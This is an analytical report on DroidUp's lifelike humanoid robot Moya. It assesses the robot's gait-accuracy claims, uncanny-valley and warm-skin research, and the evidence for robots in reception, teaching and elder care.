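Several methods could produce a figure of 92%, each with a different meaning. Engineers might have recorded the angle of a person's knee throughout a stride and compared it with Moya's. A human knee bends through about 60° in walking, so if the robot's knee was wrong by 5° on average, the error would be about 8% of the range, and DroidUp could report 92% accuracy. The engineers could instead have calculated the correlation between the two curves. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of the movement, so a robot whose knee always bent exactly half as far as a person's would score 100%, even though it would visibly shuffle. DroidUp could also have shown people a video and asked whether the walk looked human.

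SlashGear's *'Biomimetic AI Robot' Debuts In China* notes a stiffness in Moya's stride, and Thompson compared it with walking in heels. People are very good at noticing small errors in a walk. Mistimed hips or a slight delay in the arms can look wrong but barely affect an average, which may explain how a robot can score 92% and still look odd.

Even a well-defined gait score would be of limited use to a buyer, because it doesn't show whether the robot can cross a wet floor, step over a cable or recover from a child's push. Falls per 100 hours of walking would be more informative.

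### The uncanny valley

The more common objection to Moya is about how it looks. In his 1970 essay *The Uncanny Valley*, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people feel little affection for an industrial robot and rather more for a toy robot, but that their liking drops sharply when a figure looks almost human. It rises again only when the figure is nearly indistinguishable from a healthy person. Mori called this drop the "valley" and thought that movement would make it deeper.

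Mori gave the example of a realistic artificial hand, which can pass for a real one but becomes eerie when someone shakes it and feels that it is limp and cold. By this reasoning, DroidUp is right to heat Moya's skin and put something firm beneath it. But Mori advised the opposite of DroidUp's strategy. He thought designers should make robots that are appealing but obviously not human, because it is so hard to make one realistic enough to escape the uncanny valley.

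Mori offered no data, but researchers have since collected a good deal. *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners* (Mathur and Reichling, 2016) asked people to rate photographs of 80 real robots' faces. Liking rose as the faces became more human, fell, and then rose again at the most human end, much as in Mori's graph. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) combined 247 results from 72 studies and found a large average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical rating of an "uncanny" figure was lower than about 84% of the ratings of the figures it was compared with.

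But the studies in that meta-analysis relied heavily on altered faces, computer-generated characters and pictures. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) covered only robots, using 49 studies with 3,556 participants. People liked moderately human-like robots more than slightly human-like ones. It is unclear whether liking then falls for highly human-like robots such as Moya, because so few of the studies used one.

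At least one study also found direct evidence against Mori's idea. *My Robotic Doppelgänger* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009) compared people's responses to the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and to an android built to look like him. Participants did not like the android significantly less than Ishiguro, and its movement didn't make it less likeable. The study used only one unusually good android, which was sitting down, so it is weak grounds for rejecting Mori's idea, but it suggests that a lifelike robot won't necessarily repel people.

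A popular explanation for the uncanny valley is that a figure becomes disturbing when some of its features look human and others don't. For *The Thing That Should Not Be* (2012), Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 people as they watched the same movements made by a woman, an android modelled on a woman, and that android with its skin removed. The response to the android with its skin on, which looked human but moved like a machine, differed from the responses to the other two, whose appearance and movement matched.

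If mismatch is the problem, Moya's better features could make its worse ones more noticeable. A stiff walk that would be unremarkable in a metal robot looks strange in one with hair and warm skin. DroidUp would then gain more from improving the walk and the eyes, or from keeping the robot still, than from adding detail to the face. A seated Moya that only talks might well be less unsettling than one that walks.

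Public comments on Moya fit this explanation, though they are anecdotes. One viewer of the South China Morning Post's video wrote that the robot "walks like a ghost", and another promised to throw it off the balcony if it came near the bed. Three of the nine comments below Thompson's article are about the eyes, which seem to point in slightly different directions. Another reader professed to love the robot. eWeek describes a mixture of fascination and concern.

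None of this measures how the public would respond to Moya. People who feel strongly are more likely to comment, jokes attract attention, and nearly all of these viewers had watched a clip of a minute or two rather than met the robot. ITBear科技资讯's report of a crowd around Moya at the June conference doesn't measure it either, because the people in the crowd may have been curious, charmed or appalled. DroidUp could find out fairly cheaply by putting Moya and a plain humanoid in the same lobby on alternate days and counting how many visitors approach each one.

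### Does warm skin create closeness?

Li Qingdu told Shanghai Eye that robots that serve people should be warm, "almost like a living being". Thompson defended the idea by citing "many studies" on temperature and kinship, but didn't name any.

The most famous study is *Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* (2008), by Lawrence Williams and John Bargh. In its first experiment, 41 students briefly held a cup of hot or iced coffee and then read a description of a stranger. Those who had held the hot cup rated the stranger's personality as warmer, giving an average of 4.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 from those who had held the iced coffee. In the second experiment, 53 people held a hot or a cold pad and then chose a reward for themselves or for a friend. The hot pad made people more likely to choose the friend.

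Larger studies found neither effect. Lynott, Corker and colleagues (2014) repeated the pad experiment with 861 people, about 16 times as many as in the original, and holding a hot pad did not make them more generous. Chabris, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *No Evidence that Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, repeated both experiments with samples more than three times as large as the originals and also found no effect. With groups as small as those of 2008, chance alone can easily produce a half-point difference. The idea that a warm object makes people feel friendlier towards whoever is nearby should probably be abandoned.

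In Moya's case, the warm object is the robot itself. Nie, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Can You Hold My Hand?*, had 39 people watch a horror film beside a robot while holding its warm hand, its cold hand or no hand. Holding a warm hand increased feelings of friendship and trust towards the robot. This is the closest to direct support for DroidUp's claim, but each group had only about 13 people, fewer than in the coffee study that failed to replicate. The researchers also warned that a robot's touch can backfire when it doesn't feel as people expect.

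An experiment with a hugging robot provides somewhat better evidence. In *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs*, Block and Kuchenbecker (2019) had 30 people each hug a robot 12 times. The participants clearly preferred soft, warm hugs to hard, cold ones, but the padding and temperature changed together, so the preference can't be attributed to warmth alone. People also wanted the robot to squeeze them and then release them as soon as they were ready to stop, which again raises the question of how quickly Moya's cords can go slack.

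Warm skin probably makes a robot more pleasant to touch, and it would avoid the shock of Mori's cold handshake. It is much less certain that warmth makes anyone feel close to the robot, and people who preferred it after a few hugs in a laboratory might not feel the same way months later. Most people at a bank or a museum entrance would never touch the robot, so the heating would make no difference to them.

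## Could Moya do useful work at reception desks and in classrooms?

Moya could probably greet visitors and answer common questions at a reception desk if staff were nearby to handle everything else. Robots without a human face already do this, and there is little evidence that a lifelike one would do it better. The case for classrooms is weaker. Robots have helped children learn in short experiments, but a large comparison found that a tablet alone worked as well. DroidUp is also offering Moya to teenagers as a listener rather than a tutor. The company does not appear to have named a customer or a pilot for either use.

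### What a receptionist does

A visitor to a hotel or a bank usually wants to get something done, which takes several steps.

| Step | What the robot has to do | Public evidence for Moya |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell a visitor from a passer-by | A promotional article claims that it watches people as they approach |
| Greet | Make eye contact, smile and speak at the right moment | Video shows the smile and eye contact |
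| Understand | Pick out one voice in a noisy hall | Short exchanges with visitors at events; no error rate |
| Answer | Give correct, current information about this building | No published test |
| Lead the way | Walk to the right place at the visitor's pace | Video shows it walking, but not guiding anyone |
| Hand over | Recognise that it can't help, and fetch a person who can | None |

ITBear科技资讯 reports that Moya interacted fluently with visitors at the June trade conference. Exhibition halls are loud, so the conference could have been a fair test of its hearing, but the article doesn't report how often Moya misheard people or whether anyone was helping it.

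Small failure rates add up over several steps. If Moya managed each step 95% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would complete all six on about 74% of visits (0.95⁶), and staff would have to help about one visitor in four. At 99% a step, it would complete all six on about 94% of visits. Many visitors need only two or three of the steps, so a robot that answers simple questions could be useful long before it can do the whole job.

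Hearing a visitor can be harder for a robot than replying, because its microphones pick up everyone nearby, along with its own voice and motors. Software can estimate where a voice comes from by comparing when the sound reaches each microphone, and it can use a camera to check whose lips are moving. The cameras behind Moya's eyes could help with this if Moya is facing the person speaking. A parent answering for a child could still confuse the robot.

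Large language models have made it much easier for robots to answer visitors' questions. Ten years ago, designers had to script replies to the questions they expected. The remaining danger is that a robot will give a wrong answer fluently. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot misdescribed a refund rule. A bank with a talking robot in its lobby could face similar claims, so the bank would be wise to restrict Moya to information that staff have checked.

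At a reception desk, Moya would need its legs mainly to guide visitors. DroidUp does not appear to have published the robot's walking speed. At about 2.5 kilometres an hour, the pace of Li Qingdu's record-breaking robot, taking a visitor to a lift 50 metres away and returning would leave the desk empty for nearly two and a half minutes. A wheeled robot could make the same trip with less risk of falling on someone, and in many lobbies pointing the way would be enough.

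How much work the robot saves depends largely on how it hands visitors over to a person. Someone has to be close enough to take over, and a visitor who has to repeat everything to that person would have been better off going to them first.

### Pepper and the robot hotel

Robot receptionists have a discouraging history. The best known is Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid on wheels with a tablet on its chest, which the Japanese company SoftBank unveiled in 2014. Shops, banks and offices used it to greet customers. Reuters reported in June 2021 that SoftBank had stopped making Pepper the year before because of weak demand, after producing about 27,000.

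One Pepper robot performed particularly poorly during a week in an Edinburgh supermarket. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University had programmed the robot, nicknamed Fabio, to help customers at a branch of Margiotta for a BBC series. According to the Telegraph's report in January 2018, Fabio struggled to understand people over the background noise and gave some useless answers, such as directing customers who wanted beer to the alcohol section. The shop then had it offer samples of pulled pork. Fabio attracted two customers every 15 minutes, compared with 12 for a human colleague, and the shop ended the trial.

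Lifelike receptionists also predate Moya. Toshiba's android Aiko Chihira greeted shoppers at the Mitsukoshi department store in Tokyo in April 2015. It recited announcements but couldn't answer questions.

Japan's Henn na Hotel, which opened near Nagasaki the same year, also put a lifelike android at its front desk, next to robot dinosaurs. By January 2019 the hotel had removed more than half of its 243 robots, Alastair Gale and Takashi Mochizuki reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots*. The hotel removed the dinosaurs because staff had to photocopy guests' passports for them. A concierge robot couldn't answer questions about flights or local sights. Two luggage robots could reach only about two dozen of the 100 or so rooms, and broke down in rain or snow. Dolls in the bedrooms mistook snoring for speech and woke guests by asking them to repeat it.

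Current AI would fix some of these problems. A language model connected to live data can answer questions about flights, and speech recognition has improved a great deal since Fabio's week in the shop. But the dinosaur and luggage robots failed at physical work, which better conversation skills wouldn't have fixed. ITBear科技资讯 says Moya has flexible, nearly industrial-grade hands, but DroidUp does not appear to have shown the robot handling a passport, a key card or a suitcase.

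### Robots at work in 2025 and 2026

Greeting and guiding are now fairly common jobs for humanoids. *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports, citing Counterpoint, that about 19% of the roughly 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 went to guided tours and retail greeting. That is roughly 4,200 robots, slightly more than went to manufacturing and logistics combined. DroidUp is therefore entering an existing market, although shipments don't show how many of those robots are still doing these jobs six months later.

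Several companies say their robots do this work. AgiBot (2025) announced that its humanoids were receiving customers at a China Mobile service centre in Hangzhou. In a press release, AgiBot (2026) said more than 30 of its robots guided visitors and gave information across two venues at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The company also lists guiding projects with Sichuan Cultural Tourism and Guangzhou Railway. It called the conference a practical test of reliability but didn't publish results such as how many visitors the robots helped or how often staff had to step in.

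Car showrooms may be a better setting than stations or conferences because customers ask about a small range of products and a salesperson is usually nearby. AiMOGA Robotics' *From Presentation to Full-Service Reception* (2025) describes Mornine, a humanoid based on technology from the carmaker Chery, greeting a buyer, explaining a vehicle and opening its door without help. AiMOGA has since shown recordings from eight overseas outlets. Southeast Asia Connect, which reported on the recordings, notes that AiMOGA's plans for Malaysian showrooms are not independent proof that the robots satisfy customers or save labour.

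Other developers have made the job easier by simplifying the robot's surroundings. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Robot-run store debuts in Shanghai* (2026) describes a 9-square-metre shop staffed only by a Galbot robot. When a customer asks for a cola, the robot takes it from the shelf and puts it on the counter. The robot doesn't have to lead customers anywhere, and the small stock limits what they can sensibly ask for.

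Robots at the July conference also combined conversation with physical tasks. *Inside WAIC 2026* (She, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of three Robbyant robots taking an order, fetching medicine and handing it over in a mock pharmacy. A company representative said that a real Guoda pharmacy already used the system. KEENON (2026), a maker of service robots, claimed that its humanoid prepared drinks and responded to customers without a remote operator. The company uses simpler machines for high-volume delivery and cleaning. In public, Moya has mostly just talked. A robot that can only talk competes with wall-mounted screens as well as with these robots.

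### The convenience store test

AgiBot's most informative demonstration took place in a Shanghai convenience store on 2 and 3 November 2026. Six of its G2 robots, which have wheels and no lifelike skin, worked there for 24 hours while more than two million people watched online. The shop covered less than 100 square metres and had no human manager on duty from 22:00 to 06:55, according to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026).

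孙 and 游 (2026) reported in *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长* that the robots completed 1,730 tasks by the company's own count. Of these, 683 (39%) were customer greetings, or about 28 an hour, and 147 were coffees. The total is less impressive because so many of the tasks were greetings, which are easier than making coffee.

The greeter, Ahao, received the highest customer rating of the six. 新智元 describes Ahao's job as talking to customers and providing "emotional value", the same phrase DroidUp uses to sell companionship. Ahao's success is awkward for DroidUp because it suggests that a plainly mechanical robot can be a popular greeter. But this is weak evidence, since the ratings came partly from online personalities playing difficult customers for a show, and nobody compared Ahao with a lifelike robot.

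Two of the robots failed. The shelf-stocking robot was too slow and rarely took the initiative. The cleaning robot found a full bin on the night shift, left its route and went out of the shop. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) notes that the published accounts don't show whether individual robots stopped to charge or needed human help, or how their speed and cost compared with those of staff. A hotel considering Moya for its night desk would need the same information, as well as evidence that the robot would stay at its post.

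AgiBot's robots at Mitsubishi Estate's headquarters in Tokyo do a different job, carrying documents and pushing trolleys, with remote control for some tasks, according to SecurityLab's *Офисный планктон, подвинься* (2026). The trial runs from 16 November 2026 to the end of February 2027 and is meant to prepare the robots for warehouses, but it is also a useful test of how robots move among office workers. In a demonstration on 2 December, one stopped at once when a person suddenly appeared in front of it in a corridor.

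Battery life is another practical problem for robot receptionists. The walking model in the Tokyo trial, the A3 Ultra, runs for up to four hours and takes up to two to recharge. At that rate, one robot could cover at most 16 hours of a hotel's 24-hour day, and staff or a second robot would have to cover the rest. AgiBot's press release gives a longer "combined operating time" of up to eight hours, which may assume a change of battery. Moya's battery life is unknown.

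### When the novelty wears off

A robot at a door attracts attention in its first week, so short trials can make it look more useful than it is. In *Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction* (2005), Rachel Gockley and colleagues studied one for nine months. The robot, Valerie, had a fictional personality and gave directions and weather forecasts at an entrance to a Carnegie Mellon University building. Many people kept using it daily, but few conversations lasted more than 30 seconds.

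That is a respectable result for a receptionist, since most enquiries should be short. It is less encouraging for Moya, whose warm skin and subtle expressions are meant to create a sense of closeness, because a visitor may not notice either in thirty seconds.

*A Communication Robot in a Shopping Mall* (Takayuki Kanda, Masahiro Shiomi and colleagues, 2010) describes a 25-day trial of a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. The robot gave directions, recommended shops and recognised returning visitors from tags they carried. A human operator had to recognise what people said, because the software of the time was unreliable in the noise. Better speech recognition might make the operator unnecessary today. But neither this trial nor Gockley's used a lifelike walking robot, and no long field study of one in a reception job appears to exist.

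Property companies also have doubts about humanoids. *Humanoid Robots Are Here. Commercial Real Estate May Not Need Them* (Getlen, 2026) reports that the robots attract more curiosity than any other new building technology but may end up unused. Moya makes most sense where its appearance is part of the attraction, as it might be in a museum. At a bank counter, a lifelike face would be useful only if it made customers more willing to ask for help or more satisfied with the help they got.

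DroidUp does not appear to have named any hotel, bank, museum or shop that uses Moya or is testing it. An early article, *DroidUp unveils Moya humanoid robot with warm synthetic skin in Shanghai*, noted that the company had announced no customers or deployment partners. In June, ITBear科技资讯 claimed that Moya had orders from several leading companies and was already in use in multiple settings, but it identified none of them.

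### A patient listener for teenagers

In June, DroidUp pitched Moya as a patient listener for teenagers without mentioning a school subject, a session length or a role for teachers.

Some young people may tell a robot things that they wouldn't tell an adult. In *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (2022), Nida Abbasi and colleagues had 28 children aged 8 to 13 each spend about 45 minutes with Nao, a toy-like humanoid less than 60 centimetres tall. Nao asked about their feelings and took them through standard questionnaires. Some children told it things that didn't appear in the questionnaires they or their parents filled in without it.

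This gives DroidUp's idea some support, but the study was small and most of the children were younger than the teenagers DroidUp has in mind. It also tested whether a robot could help identify problems, not whether it could support a teenager through them. Hatice Gunes, one of the researchers, suggested that children might confide in Nao because it is child-sized and unthreatening. Moya is as tall as an adult and looks like one, so it could lack that advantage.

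Even if students never became attached to Moya, a school would also have to decide what to do if one of them told it about abuse or self-harm. Teachers and counsellors often have a duty to pass such information on. If Moya did the same, teenagers might stop talking to it, or feel betrayed if they hadn't known it would. DroidUp does not appear to have explained whom Moya would alert or who could see its recordings.

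### Robots as tutors

There is much more research on robots that teach. *Social Robots for Education* (Tony Belpaeme, James Kennedy and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 101 articles and found an average effect on learning of 0.70 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student above about 76% of the comparison group. The effect is close to the 0.79 that Kurt VanLehn (2011) estimated for human tutors.

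The comparison makes the robots look better than they are, because they taught narrow tasks, often in a single session. The review also combined studies that had compared robots with different alternatives. To test whether a robot's body affects learning, an experiment has to teach one group with a robot and give another group the same teaching without one.

In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* (2012), Daniel Leyzberg and colleagues gave 100 people a set of puzzles. Some received personalised advice from a robot in the room, while others got it from a video of the robot or from its voice alone. Two further groups received random advice or none. When people later repeated a puzzle, those who had been with the robot improved their times the most. This is good evidence that physical presence can help, at least with puzzles.

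A larger study of schoolwork found no such advantage. Paul Vogt and colleagues taught English words to 194 Dutch children aged five and six over seven lessons for *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (2019). Some children learned from a Nao robot with a tablet, and others from the tablet alone. Both groups learned and remembered about the same amount. Nao's gestures, which acted out the meanings of words, made no difference either. The researchers had published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it less likely that the result came from picking a convenient analysis. This study should count for more than the puzzle experiment in judging what a robot would add to a classroom.

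More expressive behaviour can get in the way of learning. In *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (2015), James Kennedy, Paul Baxter and Tony Belpaeme had a robot teach children about prime numbers. Children learned a significant amount from a robot that only followed the teaching strategy, but not from one that was also sociable and adaptive. The sociable behaviour may have distracted them. Moya's tilting head and changing expressions could also distract children during a maths lesson, although they might be welcome in a conversation.

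Novelty fades in schools too. *Interactive Robots as Social Partners and Peer Tutors for Children*, by Takayuki Kanda, Takayuki Hirano and colleagues (2004), describes a two-week trial of two English-speaking robots in a Japanese primary school. Children crowded round the robots in the first week and largely lost interest in the second, but those who kept talking to them improved their English. A school that bought Moya would need it to hold pupils' interest for years.

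None of these studies tested a robot like Moya on teenagers. Takuya Hashimoto, Naoki Kato and Hiroshi Kobayashi (2011) used a robot that looked more like Moya, a lifelike android called Saya, to give science lessons at a Japanese primary school, but an operator controlled it. Moya may teach better than any of these robots because it can use a modern language model, but a tablet can use one too.

### What a body would have to add

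Three randomised trials from 2026 tested AI tutors that had no body, with very different results.

| Trial | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | School students using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, led by teachers | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, using Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the AI tutor |
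| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Students of 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

If scores follow a bell curve, the Sierra Leone result would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and the American university result would move an average student down to about the 36th. The students differed in age, country and subject, so the trials can't show exactly why the results diverged. But access to an AI tutor clearly isn't enough to improve learning, and in Sierra Leone a teacher organised its use.

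The best argument for a robot comes from the Tennessee trial, where students seldom used an AI tutor that was one click away on a screen. A robot that came over and asked how the homework was going would be harder to ignore. But a teacher could also get students to use the software by setting aside 20 minutes for it, and Kanda's primary school study suggests that students might learn to ignore the robot too.

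Using a tutor more wouldn't necessarily help students. Those at the American university may have done worse because the tutor did too much of their thinking for them, though there are other possible explanations. If that was the reason, a tutor that students found more engaging could make the problem worse.

DroidUp could test whether Moya's body helps students by having one group talk to the robot for a term while another uses the same software on a tablet. If Moya is meant to teach, researchers would compare how much the two groups learned. If it is meant to listen, they would compare the students' wellbeing and check whether those with serious problems reached a counsellor sooner. DroidUp does not appear to have announced such a trial or named a school that is using Moya.

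Moya would also reach far fewer students than software can. If it held ten-minute conversations for six hours a day in a school of 600, each student would get a turn about once every 17 school days.

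## Could Moya help in hospitals and elder care?

Moya could probably direct visitors in a hospital and keep some older people company for short periods. It is very unlikely to lift or bathe anyone. Other social robots have sometimes reduced loneliness or distress among older people, but many of the trials were small, and the robots in them looked little like Moya. DroidUp does not appear to have published a trial of Moya with patients or care-home residents.

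### Three jobs that "healthcare" can mean

| Job | Does DroidUp claim it? | Could Moya do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and guiding people in hospitals | Not specifically | Plausible, with staff nearby |
| Company, conversation and reminders for older people | Yes, to ease loneliness | Plausible, but the benefit is uncertain |
| Physical care, such as lifting, bathing and turning | Unclear; it claims only to "assist nursing" | Very unlikely |

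The promotional article in ITBear科技资讯 doesn't explain what "assisting nursing" involves. Reminding a resident to take medicine or calling a nurse would count.

Hospitals have already tried robots as guides. *Robo-companion* (Willmer, 2025) describes ARI, a humanoid that answered patients' questions and helped them find their way around the Broca Hospital in Paris, which specialises in day care for older people. According to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, the project's own researchers announced in 2024 that the robots, which have no silicone skin, had performed well at greeting visitors and guiding them to appointments.

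Many people imagine a robot nurse providing physical care. An August 2024 article on the website of Shanghai's science and technology commission (STCSM, 2024) describes a 92-year-old hospital patient who wanted the humanoid she had seen in a video, feeding older people and helping them from wheelchair to bed. Her son had to explain that the video was AI-generated and no such robot existed. In June 2026, ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) still described home robots that are both helpful and lifelike as "mostly a pipe dream".

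Moya is too light to lift patients, because a patient's weight would tip it over. Robear, an experimental robot built by the Japanese research institute RIKEN to lift patients out of bed, weighed 140 kg. Even offering an arm to an unsteady resident would be risky, because someone who stumbled could pull Moya over.

### China's shortage of carers

China had about 310 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2024, 22% of its population, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. The National Health Commission expects more than 400 million by around 2035. Chinese media commonly report that the country needs about 6 million care workers for older people but has about 500,000. The size of the gap depends on the staffing ratio used in the estimate, but it is clearly large.

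Much of the work that needs more carers is physical. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that older people want robots to help prevent falls, while caregivers want help moving people. Moya would relieve a shortage of carers only if its conversations freed staff for other work. In a home where staff already have little time to sit and talk, it may not free much of their time, and the home would then need as many carers as before, though residents might still benefit.

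The Chinese government is promoting the use of robots in elder care. In January 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for elder-care reform that called for work on humanoid robots. That June, the industry and civil affairs ministries announced a pilot programme, running until 2027, in which robot developers work with care providers to test their products in real settings. DroidUp does not appear to have announced that it is taking part.

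In February 2025, the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 63310, a standard developed under China's leadership. It sets performance criteria for robots that help people live independently in connected homes, which DroidUp is not yet targeting.

None of this is set aside for buying Moya, and the most direct new support goes to care services. Under a scheme announced in July 2025, older people with moderate or severe disabilities can receive vouchers worth up to 800 yuan a month. One Moya costs as much as 1,500 of these vouchers at full value. The pilot programme could give DroidUp a care home to test in, which may be more useful to the company at this stage than a subsidy.

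### A robot seal and the same seal switched off

The best-known trial of a care robot used Paro, a furry robot modelled on a baby harp seal. Paro moves its flippers, opens and closes its eyes and responds to touch, but doesn't talk. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned nine homes to Paro, ten to a Paro with its robotic features disabled, and nine to usual care. Residents in the first two groups spent 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks.

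Residents looked at the working Paro robot more than at the disabled one (by 0.61 standard deviations) and talked to it more (by 0.29). Compared with usual care, Paro slightly increased pleasure (0.20) and slightly reduced the agitation visible on video (0.12). But when staff rated agitation over the previous two weeks, the groups did not differ. The working robot was no better than the disabled one at improving mood or reducing agitation.

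This result is awkward for anyone selling an expensive care robot, because much of the benefit may have come from having a soft object to hold, or from a visitor who brought it three times a week. Researchers can find out only by including a group that gets the object without the robotics, and they still don't always do so. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) compared one session a week with three in Japanese group homes, and left out an untreated group on the grounds that many studies already supported Paro.

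Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including children as well as older adults. They found a significant benefit in only one of seven areas, the behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia, which robots improved by 0.44 standard deviations. That result was fragile, because leaving out any one of five of the six trials made it non-significant. The averages for depression, agitation and quality of life favoured robots, but could easily have come from chance. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical use, and that robots should add to human care rather than replace it.

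The largest effect on those dementia symptoms was in a four-month trial of Joy for All, a mass-market robot pet. This result gives no reason to think that a more sophisticated robot does more good, though one trial can't establish that Joy for All works better than Paro.

### Does a robot make people less lonely?

The evidence on loneliness, which DroidUp promises to relieve, is more encouraging. In *Wired for companionship*, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) combined 19 studies with a total of 1,083 older people and found that social robots reduced loneliness by 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was larger in care homes and hospitals than in people's own homes, which suits DroidUp's plan to sell to institutions first.

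The true effect is probably smaller. Eleven of the 19 studies had no comparison group, so people may have felt better because researchers took an interest in them. The results also showed signs that small studies with disappointing findings had gone unpublished. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash argue that very bad results would be rare anyway, because a companion robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier, but that doesn't account for missing studies in which the robot made no difference. The studies with comparison groups did find a larger average reduction (0.88), but their results varied widely, and one study in a Turkish hospital had an exceptionally large effect. None of the studies that gave a duration lasted longer than 12 weeks.

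It is also unclear whether a robot needs to talk. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between robot pets, humanoids and voice assistants. *Digital bridges to social connection*, a 2025 review, found that robot pets reduced loneliness and conversational robots did not. However, it included only two studies of each, and one of the conversational robots was for younger people.

Murayama and Takase (2025) tested conversation more directly in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, a trial of 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. About half received BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks, and the others received nothing. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group, on a scale from 20 to 80. The improvement was real but modest, less than half the 7-point difference the researchers had treated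 as meaningful when planning the trial.

But in most of these conversations, trained human operators wrote what BOCCO emo said. They were on duty day and night to read each person's messages and compose sympathetic replies. Family members could also send messages through the robot. The trial is therefore good evidence for regular human contact delivered by a robot, but much weaker evidence for Moya, whose replies are supposed to come from software.

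Some evidence suggests that a companion robot can help carers. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of Kabochan, a child-like talking doll, with 103 nursing-home residents. Caregivers' distress over residents' symptoms fell while the robot was there, and the symptoms returned after the researchers took it away. That pattern suggests the robot was responsible, but it also means a home might have to keep paying for the robot to keep the benefit.

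### Would older people want a robot that looks human?

None of the robots named in these reviews is a lifelike adult. The humanoids are mostly Nao, Pepper and child-like figures, so the trials cannot show whether Moya's face and skin would help. Researchers studying robots that look human have mainly asked people what they think of them.

Surveys about care robots are not promising for DroidUp. *Designing Socially Assistive Robots for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementia Patients* (2020) cites a Paris survey in which mechanical-looking humanoids were the most popular robots for dementia care and android-like ones were clearly unpopular. In a Spanish and Polish survey, most potential users and caregivers wanted a robot no taller than the user, and preferably chest height. At 1.65 metres, Moya would be taller than many older women and much taller than anyone in a wheelchair.

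Green, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, surveyed 116 people, most of them relatives caring for someone with dementia. Carers often worried that humanoids such as Pepper and Nao would frighten people with dementia. Moya might frighten them more or less than these plainly mechanical robots. The 11 respondents with dementia had more varied views. One called the robot seal Paro too infantile, another said it was not age-appropriate, and a third would have preferred Pepper to "a pretend seal". An adult-looking robot might suit people like these three, who find a cuddly animal patronising.

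There is also a reasonable theoretical case for human form. *Developing an effective care model to empower caregivers* (2026) argues that gestures, gaze and an expressive voice make humanoids suitable for therapy that depends on emotional engagement. But a robot can have all of these without passing for a person. In *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers*, O'Sullivan (2026) describes a woman in a Chinese care home who jokes with a humanoid that has realistic skin and accepts it as a companion. The article gives few verifiable details, so it is at most a sign that some residents don't mind such robots.

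### What a care home would need to check

Besides data on falls and emergency stops, a care home would need to know how to clean the robot. Silicone absorbs little water and withstands many disinfectants, so smooth areas such as the cheeks should wipe clean. Hair, clothing, lips and the seams around joints are harder to clean. The heated skin is close to the temperature at which many bacteria from the human body grow best, so it shouldn't stay damp. DroidUp does not appear to have published cleaning instructions or a list of safe disinfectants.

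Cleaning matters more if residents share the robot. The professional carers and managers in Green's survey strongly preferred giving each person their own, partly for infection control and partly to avoid disputes. No home is likely to give every resident a Moya. One shared Moya working 30 hours a week could provide 24 residents with three sessions each, if its battery lasted and nothing broke. This assumes 15-minute sessions like Paro's, with 10 minutes between them for cleaning and moving the robot.

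The cameras behind Moya's eyes also raise a privacy problem. China's Personal Information Protection Law treats health information and biometric data, such as face scans, as sensitive, and generally requires separate consent to process them. A resident with dementia may be unable to consent, or may agree and then object later the same day. A robot in a shared room would also film roommates, visitors and staff.

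Green and colleagues, however, found that people with dementia and family carers often accepted monitoring if it improved safety, and some wanted recordings that could expose abuse by staff. Care providers were more cautious, perhaps because they would be responsible for the data. A care home would need to know what Moya records, whether the recordings leave the building and who can switch the cameras off.

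### Would Moya be a medical device?

Whether Moya counts as a medical device under China's regulations depends largely on its intended use. The definition covers equipment and software intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease. A robot that chats with residents and tells them when lunch is served should fall outside that definition, but Moya would probably meet it if DroidUp sold the robot to treat depression, reduce the symptoms of dementia or monitor a heart condition.

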